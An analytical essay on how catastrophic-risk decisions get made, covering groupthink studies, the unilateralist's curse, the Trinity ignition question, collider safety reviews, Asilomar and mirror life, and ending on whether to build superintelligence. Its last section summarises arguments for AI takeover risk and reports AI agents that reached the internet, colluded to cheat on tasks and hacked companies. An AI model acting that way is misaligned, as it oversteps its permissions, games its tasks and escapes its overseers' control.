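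Sandberg suggests several virtues for a civilisation, beginning with epistemic virtues, which are traits that help people reach the truth. A truthful civilisation keeps its picture of itself close to the facts, and a humble one expects to be wrong about some things. A cautious civilisation avoids extreme risks, and a brave one handles risk well. A patient civilisation limits its use of scarce resources and starts projects that will bring benefits only in the distant future. Sandberg also includes care for the environment and stewardship of technology, with the control of chlorofluorocarbons as an example. Some familiar virtues do not apply to civilisations. A civilisation probably feels no pleasure, so it cannot be temperate, and a single global civilisation cannot be friendly because there are no others.

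Humanity would need these virtues before it could begin a long reflection, so it cannot rely on the reflection to develop them. Sandberg suggests building them gradually, by improving some institutions and then using those to improve other institutions.

### Objections to relying on character

The most obvious objection to comparing humanity to a teenager is that humanity is not an agent. Sandberg concedes that states answer to no common authority and that humanity has little control over what it does as a whole. It has some, as the treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons show, and may acquire more. But a world government that could act for everyone might be cruel or foolish, so becoming an agent would not make humanity virtuous.

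Ord allows that civilizational virtues may only be a useful way to diagnose weaknesses. The objection does not rule out this modest reading, because "humanity is impatient" can be shorthand for facts about budgets and elections. The shorthand becomes a problem when people use it to give advice. No one in particular can act on advice that humanity should be patient, but a parliament can act on advice to fund sea defences for the next 50 years.

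Virtues also don't settle a choice when they conflict. In the launch example, where the technology has a 90% chance of being safe, caution seems to favour waiting and courage launching. Sandberg describes a courageous civilisation as one that manages risk "in a well-adjusted way", and Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness. These definitions remove the conflict only for someone who already knows how much risk is right. Practical wisdom does not help much either, because two sensible people may disagree and have no calculation to check.

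This is a serious weakness compared with a decision rule, whose assumptions people can inspect. Virtues are more useful before the final choice. An adviser needs courage to tell an enthusiastic minister about a 10% risk of catastrophe, and caution to test that figure before relying on it. The two virtues work together here, and a rule applied to honest, well-tested figures is much more likely to give a good answer.

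The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris drew another objection from psychology, arguing that situations affect conduct more than character does. They used experiments like one from 1973, in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at a Princeton seminary past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk in another building. About 63% of the students who had time to spare offered to help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made little difference.

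Defenders of virtue reply that real virtue is rare and that one rushed afternoon is a poor test of it. This defends the theory but does little to help a country that has to rely on ordinary ministers. A better response is to arrange situations so that ordinary people behave well, as Kennedy did by leaving the room. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1952 experiment with groups in which only one member knew the right answer. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of the groups answered correctly, compared with 36% when the leader was inactive.

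### Does a careful process lead to better outcomes?

If institutions can make up for weaknesses of character, governments that follow careful procedures should get better results. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that they do. He blamed several American failures, including the Bay of Pigs, on groupthink, in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop appraising their options realistically. But Janis chose the cases himself and judged both the quality of the decision-making and the outcome in each one.

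Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the idea more systematically. They examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973, and scored each case for seven defects:

- considering too few options
- considering too few objectives
- failing to re-examine the preferred option
- failing to reconsider rejected options
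- searching poorly for information
- interpreting information in a biased way
- making no plans for what might go wrong

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse results on both measures. This is only a correlation across 19 cases, and the hardest crises may have caused both the bad procedures and the bad outcomes.

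In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) looked more closely at the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19. Welch found that newer evidence showed the sources behind its score to be incomplete, and questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria. Herek, Janis and Huth, who conducted the study, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). If new documents can change the score of the best-known case, the scores of more obscure ones must be even less certain. A single score also cannot capture McCauley's point about the same crisis, that the group decided hastily to use force and then carefully considered how.

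Later research supports the general finding. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 experts to rate the outcomes. The group's structure and how it handled information were both related to the outcomes, while stress and lack of time made very little difference. This is encouraging because a government can change its procedures more easily than it can choose which crises it faces.

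Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book extends the research to 39 cases. Their method is a clear improvement on Janis's, because they scored the procedures separately from the outcomes, using fixed definitions, and did not tell the experts who rated the outcomes what the study was testing. But they still relied on memoirs and histories by people who knew how each decision had ended and may have looked harder for mistakes when it ended badly.

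*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examines which conditions led to poor handling of information in the earlier 19 crises. They include leaders with no tradition of impartiality, a lack of methodical procedures, closed-mindedness and a group's inflated view of itself. Some of these are also individual vices, but an incoming government can address the first two without changing anyone's personality.

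Evidence from outside foreign policy is less favourable. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, studied 30 teams facing organisational crises. Defects in decision making did not predict how well the teams performed, and one group of groupthink symptoms was associated with better performance. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, describe a laboratory study in which groups with open-minded leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members already knew each other made no difference, although Janis had thought that closeness was essential to groupthink.

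Kelman and colleagues interviewed 20 heads of American federal agencies, ten whom experts had nominated as outstanding and ten chosen at random. Both groups described careful ways of making decisions. The outstanding heads differed from the others more in how much they valued decisiveness, so Kelman and colleagues suggest that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. The sample is small, and the executives were describing their own conduct. Careful procedures may also be essential but so common among senior officials that they no longer distinguish the best from the rest.

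Critical choices are probably more like the foreign-policy crises than like running an agency, so the case for careful procedures is reasonably good. None of these studies can measure how much a good process improves results that appear only after a century.

### The unilateralist's curse

Careful procedures inside one government do not help if another government, a company or a laboratory can act alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everyone.

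Suppose five laboratories could each release a new organism that would do more harm than good. All five care only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. In general, if N actors each have a probability p of making this mistake,

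chance that someone acts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 20 laboratories it is 88%, even though each one is as careful as before. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item's value most.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If a good treaty needs five governments' signatures, and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it bad, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore stop most harmful releases but also many good ones. The proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence faces this problem.

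Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. One way to do this is to share information and reasons before anyone decides. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

Another way is for each actor to consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of the five laboratories judges correctly 90% of the time. If one thinks it good and the other four think it bad, the odds that it is good are 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729. A laboratory's decision affects the outcome only if the others hold back, so it seems the laboratory should hold back too.

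The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that this reasoning undermines itself if every laboratory follows it, because they all hold back whatever they believe, and their silence is then no evidence about whether the release is bad. The post derives a consistent strategy in which each actor who favours the release goes ahead only some of the time. With five laboratories, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, each one that favours the release should go ahead about 50% of the time. The chance of a harmful release then falls from 41% to 23%, but 5% of good releases never happen.

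A majority vote does much better. A harmful release passes only if at least three of the five laboratories are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.9%, and the chance of rejecting a good release is the same. This advantage depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same study, they will all be wrong whenever it is faulty, and a vote leaves the risk at 10%.

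Bostrom and colleagues also suggest following existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, or, when a vote is impossible, imagining how it would go. Their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," means that people need to change only their conduct, not their minds.

It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to release the organism vote, the result favours going ahead, because laboratories that considered the research too dangerous to begin are left out. Letting everyone the release would affect vote removes this bias and has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy, but many of those people will know little about the organism.

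### When deference is wrong

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, who had earlier devised the urn example about unknown odds, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Many other people had access to them, and presumably most thought a leak would do more harm than good. The principle of conformity therefore seems to imply that Ellsberg should have kept quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might have wanted to see the papers. This gives the right answer but makes the principle easy to manipulate, since someone who expects to lose one vote can imagine another with different voters. A better reply is that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Officials who helped run a failing war had their own reasons to keep the papers secret, so their silence was weak evidence that secrecy was best.

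*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, through punishment, loyalty to friends and the loss of funding or promotion, and that more deference would add to these obstacles. Its examples of people who did good by defying others include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may sometimes have offset too much conformity, but add that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures.

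These examples support dissent and refusal more than they support acting alone in general. If Semmelweis had been wrong, hospitals could have gone back to their old routines. Petrov's judgement made an irreversible step less likely. A laboratory's decision to release an organism that nobody can recapture is different, and the case for deference there is much stronger.

Deference is also unnecessary when other people will catch the mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but may have side effects. The researcher should still pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find such dangers. The inventor of leaded petrol in the 1920s should have been far more careful, because governments then did little to control pollution. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most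 for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. A large company may need to worry about it more than a small one, because a large company can get a product to so many people that governments find the product hard to withdraw.

A group that relies on voting also has to protect its dissenters. If members not only obey the majority's decision but also adopt its opinion, their mistakes are no longer independent, and the majority becomes less reliable. A laboratory can forbid its staff to release an organism on their own authority and still encourage them to argue for its release, or to tell a regulator when they think the majority is making a dangerous mistake.

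## How were past decisions about potentially catastrophic technologies made?

Laboratories and governments have already faced a few decisions of this kind. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes a choice between taking a gamble that will greatly improve human life if it succeeds but may end civilisation if it fails, and living without the benefit. Baum compares this "great downside dilemma" to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is broke and seriously ill might accept. In the launch example, if waiting were impossible, launching would have a higher expected value than renouncing whenever the chance that the technology is safe exceeded 40%. If life without the technology were worth 10 points instead of 40, that threshold would fall to 10%.

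Baum finds two historical precedents. One is the first nuclear test, which American physicists carried out during the Second World War. The other is a radio message that Frank Drake and other astronomers sent in 1974 from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico towards a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Nobody knew then, or knows now, whether contact with another civilisation would help or harm humanity. The astronomers were under no pressure to send the message, and a reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years, so nobody has learned anything about the risk from the outcome. Other people have since sent messages to nearer stars.

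### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled that the two men thought they would need experiments to rule the danger out. They kept working on the bomb in the meantime because they feared that Germany would build one first.

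Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked Teller's idea and found it "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller then asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem in more detail. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the test. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates:

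1. They took the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei as the main danger, since nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen.
2. Nobody had measured how often such nuclei fuse. They estimated this from the size of the nuclei, which gave a deliberately high figure.
3. They calculated how quickly the hot electrons would lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
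4. They divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor.

A safety factor above 1 means that the reaction dies out. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but fell to about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is far larger. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, said that nobody had told the experimenters directly why their work mattered.

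Bethe (2020), an early article reposted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes a separate argument based on a comparison with stars. Nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than in a star, and even in stars the important reactions are extremely slow.

The physicists who ran the project decided among themselves that the test could go ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote about American nuclear planning, found no evidence that they had raised the question with civilian leaders. Accounts differ about the criterion they used. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, traces the best-known version to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in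 three million, which is nine times smaller.

Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "simply impossible". Soon after the war, according to Time, Bethe had told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Ball also doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The calculation of Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gives another reason for doubt, because it produces a ratio of energy loss to energy gain, which cannot be converted into a probability. Bethe also recalled that Compton had never seen the calculations. If Compton did set a threshold, it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that the test met it.

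A limit of three in a million would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, not counting later generations. That might have seemed tolerable in a war that had killed tens of millions, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945, which removed the original reason for running the risk. There is no sign that anyone reconsidered the limit, probably because the leading physicists regarded the matter as closed. The bomb worked without igniting the atmosphere. That October, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

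### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it produced 15. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, explains that the fuel contained both lithium-6, which the designers expected to react, and lithium-7, which they assumed would do almost nothing. But neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, which fuelled much more fusion.

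The fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. One fisherman died. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure and that the death toll is disputed. The officials in charge had treated the yield as an engineering forecast and planned around it. They knew a mistake could be deadly, and they employed some of the best nuclear physicists in the world.

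Nielsen is glad that these experts made their mistake about the lithium reaction rather than in the nitrogen calculation. But the yield calculation was easier to get wrong. To predict the yield, the designers had to include every important reaction and get each one about right. To show that the atmosphere would not ignite, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, so their conclusion could have been right despite many mistakes. Still, overlooking a reaction, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium-7, could have undermined either calculation.

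### Correcting for a flawed argument

Suppose scientists conclude that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure is the probability of catastrophe if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not, and adding the probabilities of these two cases gives

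P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong, and that the risk of catastrophe would then be one in a thousand. The total is

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The table shows the corrected risk for other assumptions, always starting from an estimate of one in a billion.

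| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if wrong: 1 in 10 | Risk if wrong: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if wrong: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The theory may be right but the model may omit something, which is how they classify Castle Bravo. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

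Evidence from medicine gives some indication of how often arguments are wrong. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that the top journals give. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists who assess whether the world could end presumably take more care, but their arguments are also much longer.

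The risk if the argument is wrong is much harder to estimate, and it affects the result just as much. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make that thing dangerous. For example, correcting an arithmetic error in the nitrogen calculation would most likely change the safety factor only slightly. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has a good way to estimate this risk. Their formula is most useful for showing what a very low estimate leaves out, and the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration.

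The possibility of a flawed proof weakens the story about Compton's threshold. Even if the physicists had proved ignition impossible, a 1% chance that the proof was flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of ignition if it was, would have given a total risk of one in 100,000, more than three times the limit that Buck reported. To meet that limit, Compton would have needed both a proof and evidence of how reliable it was.

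One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, the risks of dropping it and not dropping it cancel out, as in simple cluelessness. Another objection is that their own argument may be flawed. They reply that even if there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the overall estimate is still about one in 10 million.

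The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Bethe's comparison with the stars helped in this way, but it was not fully independent because both arguments relied on the same nuclear physics. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess a risk and another try to show that it is real.

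### Reviewing particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned that the collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing "strange" quarks. He thought a disaster implausible, but if strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had converted the whole planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, notes the irony that a reply meant to calm fears about black holes started a fear of strangelets.

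The laboratory asked a panel of physicists to investigate. Wilczek himself was a member, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the panel considered black holes, strangelets and a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It found all three "firmly excluded" and saw no reason for delay. Another group of physicists, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, judged the collider safe "beyond reasonable doubt". They conceded that strangelets are poorly understood and that someone could always invent a hypothesis to defeat their argument.

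Both groups relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than any collider can produce. This argument has a gap, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Moon too fast to stop, whereas one made by two colliding beams could be slow enough to stay on Earth. The second group therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets they made would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The group calculated from this that the risk was less than two in a billion for each year of operation.

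Taken at face value, that limit allows up to 12 expected deaths a year in a world of 6 billion people. But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument behind it. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there is a 0.3% chance that at least one does. If the risk of catastrophe would be one in a thousand in that case, the possibility of a mistake adds about three in a million to the overall risk, far more than the calculated limit.

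RHIC began operating in 2000, and the laboratory relied on a flawed safety argument for five years before the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the problem. Even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets, everyone alive would be on one that had survived, so Earth's survival is not by itself good evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by looking at when Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. The panel's conclusion was still correct, which supports the view that a flawed safety argument often has a true conclusion.

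The reasoning about black holes changed too. Wilczek had argued in 1999 that colliders were too weak to make them. Later advances in string theory undermined his assumptions, and some physicists began to hope that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva, would produce tiny black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed such evaporation, and critics asked why the Earth's safety should depend on it.

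CERN relied mainly on its own theorists for a new safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Its argument about black holes drew on a detailed study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which had three layers. First, several theories predict that small black holes evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth, where they would already have done any harm they could. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer matters only if the ones before it fail.

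They still did not think the report should settle the question. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the risk in that case would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had given a reason to think it was. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar complaint about a talk in which Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, because the chance of an error in the reasoning is vastly greater than that.

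CERN started the collider in September 2008 without any further analysis of this kind, and a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against it for lack of jurisdiction. The collider has since found the Higgs boson and has harmed nobody. In effect, both laboratories decided to proceed if physicists could find no credible way for the experiments to cause a disaster. They published no limit on acceptable risk and did not weigh the risk against the value of the research. Their physical arguments were strong, but most of the people who judged those arguments were physicists, whose profession wanted the experiments to go ahead.

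### The Asilomar conference

Biologists in the 1970s had no comparable calculation. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until the dangers had been assessed. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

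In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew how likely an accident was, and the participants disagreed sharply. They decided to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the danger. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in an ordinary laboratory with simple safeguards. Riskier ones required sealed rooms and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few kinds of experiment were too dangerous to do with the methods then available. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

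This approach resembles the reversible steps that economists and flood planners recommend. Using weakened bacteria limited the harm a mistake could do, and the results of early experiments helped officials decide what to allow next. The pause was short, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by bacteria with a human gene. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research.

Critics complained that the scientists at Asilomar were regulating themselves. The organisers left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard. The scientists also had advantages that others may lack. Few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on government grants that officials could withhold. Since the feared danger turned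 out to be small, the case provides little evidence about whether the containment would have stopped a dangerous organism.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that antibodies and antibiotics might not work against such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

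In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*, along with a long technical report. Some of them had hoped to create a mirror cell one day. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that they called for a moratorium. They had no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, and no mirror organism existed to test. They argued from the known biology of immune systems and predators.

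They were asking people to give up very little, because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which may last longer in the body as drugs and which chemists can make without a living cell. Even critics of the precautionary principle accept caution in a case similar to this one. Ireland reports that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such work, some of it as recently as 2019.

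Deciding what else to restrict is harder. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned that other research could open the way to mirror life. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. Someone could eventually combine the two. By March 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had concluded that further progress could lower the cost of making mirror life and enable more people to try. The board rated the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from mirror life that can copy itself as "extraordinarily high".

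A ban on finished mirror cells would not restrict useful chemistry, but it might apply only when a determined laboratory was one step from making them. Banning an earlier step, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, would leave more time but also restrict drug research. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the organisation, argued at a meeting in Geneva for clear and narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules. A narrow rule is easier to agree on and to check. But because of the unilateralist's curse, any voluntary rule, narrow or broad, becomes less reliable as more laboratories gain the ability to break it.

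Experts quoted by Ireland think that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, and RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) has the same range. The guide is meant to give officials basic facts for a policy discussion that is only beginning. Biologists raised the alarm earlier in the technology's development than the physicists of 1942, who were already working on the bomb when Teller asked his question. Nobody yet knows whether the warning will keep mirror life from being created.

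### Learning from gambles that people survived

None of these decisions ended civilisation, but that is weak evidence that the people who made them were careful enough. If a civilisation takes five gambles that each carry a 10% risk of destroying it, it has a 59% chance of surviving them all. Suppose a historian starts out thinking it equally likely that the gambles carried no risk and that each carried a 10% risk. After learning that the civilisation survived all five, the historian should still think there is about a 37% chance that the gambles were risky.

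Even this may overstate what survival proves. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about planets applies to history too. Suppose 1,000 worlds each take the five risky gambles, and in another 1,000 worlds the gambles are safe. About 590 of the first group survive, and their historians find the same unbroken record of success as historians in the second group. This is an extreme form of survivorship bias, because the failures leave nobody to write about them. Philosophers disagree about how much people should infer from their own survival.

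Accidents that people survive do not have this problem. Castle Bravo is informative because it went badly wrong and people survived to report it, and it shows how large an error expert physicists can make about their own design. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a theory about a rare catastrophe also predicts how often smaller accidents happen, researchers can test it against the record of those accidents. For mirror life, they could look at how often ordinary bacteria escape from secure laboratories, but no such record exists for the ignition of an atmosphere.

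The choice of cases is also biased. Historians know about the Trinity and collider decisions because somebody raised the alarm beforehand. The inventors of chlorofluorocarbons held no debate about catastrophic risk, and technologies that people abandoned leave few records. Five or six cases are too few to correct for this bias, especially when they differ as much as a wartime bomb and a physics experiment.

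There is also no record of what would have happened if people had chosen differently. If biologists had ignored Berg's letter, they might have done the same research safely a year or two earlier. If the physicists had waited for the Oak Ridge measurements before testing the bomb, the war with Japan would have ended differently, and nobody knows how many people would have died. A good outcome cannot settle whether the physicists of 1945 made a good decision, because bad decisions can also turn out well, as when someone plays Russian roulette for a million dollars and wins.

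The cases are better evidence about how to check a safety argument. The RHIC panel included distinguished physicists, but two people outside it found the gap in its argument. They didn't need data from the collider, so the laboratory could have asked for a similar outside review before switching the machine on.

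## Should superintelligence be built, and when?

Physicists wrote down a safety argument for a particle collider that outsiders could check, but nobody has a comparable argument for superintelligence. People who agree that superintelligence could kill everyone still disagree about whether to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide ban. Nick Bostrom, who has warned about human extinction for more than two decades, calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could gain from superintelligence even if it is very dangerous. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

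### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They and their colleagues give a shorter version in an online essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), which has four main steps:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the game of Go, AI went within a year from never having beaten the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.
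2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, since long and difficult tasks require persistence.
3. Its goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Developers shape an AI system through training and cannot write its goals in directly.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, but that governments can still prevent this. They propose an indefinite treaty banning advanced AI, the computing facilities it needs and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence, but only after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Their dispute with him is therefore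 mostly about timing.

The third and fourth steps are the most disputed. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström answers in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to expect a good outcome, he should state them. Amodei's point is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of disaster, but it gives little reason for confidence, because unreliable theories can also lead people to underestimate a danger.

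Events in 2026 gave the third step some support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet over the summer, worked together to cheat on tasks and hacked other companies. Nobody had intended this, but the agents were not superintelligent and people stopped them, so the episode is much weaker evidence for the fourth step. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, thinks it unwise to wait for clearer evidence and urges governments to act before there is another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

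### How far experts differ about the risk

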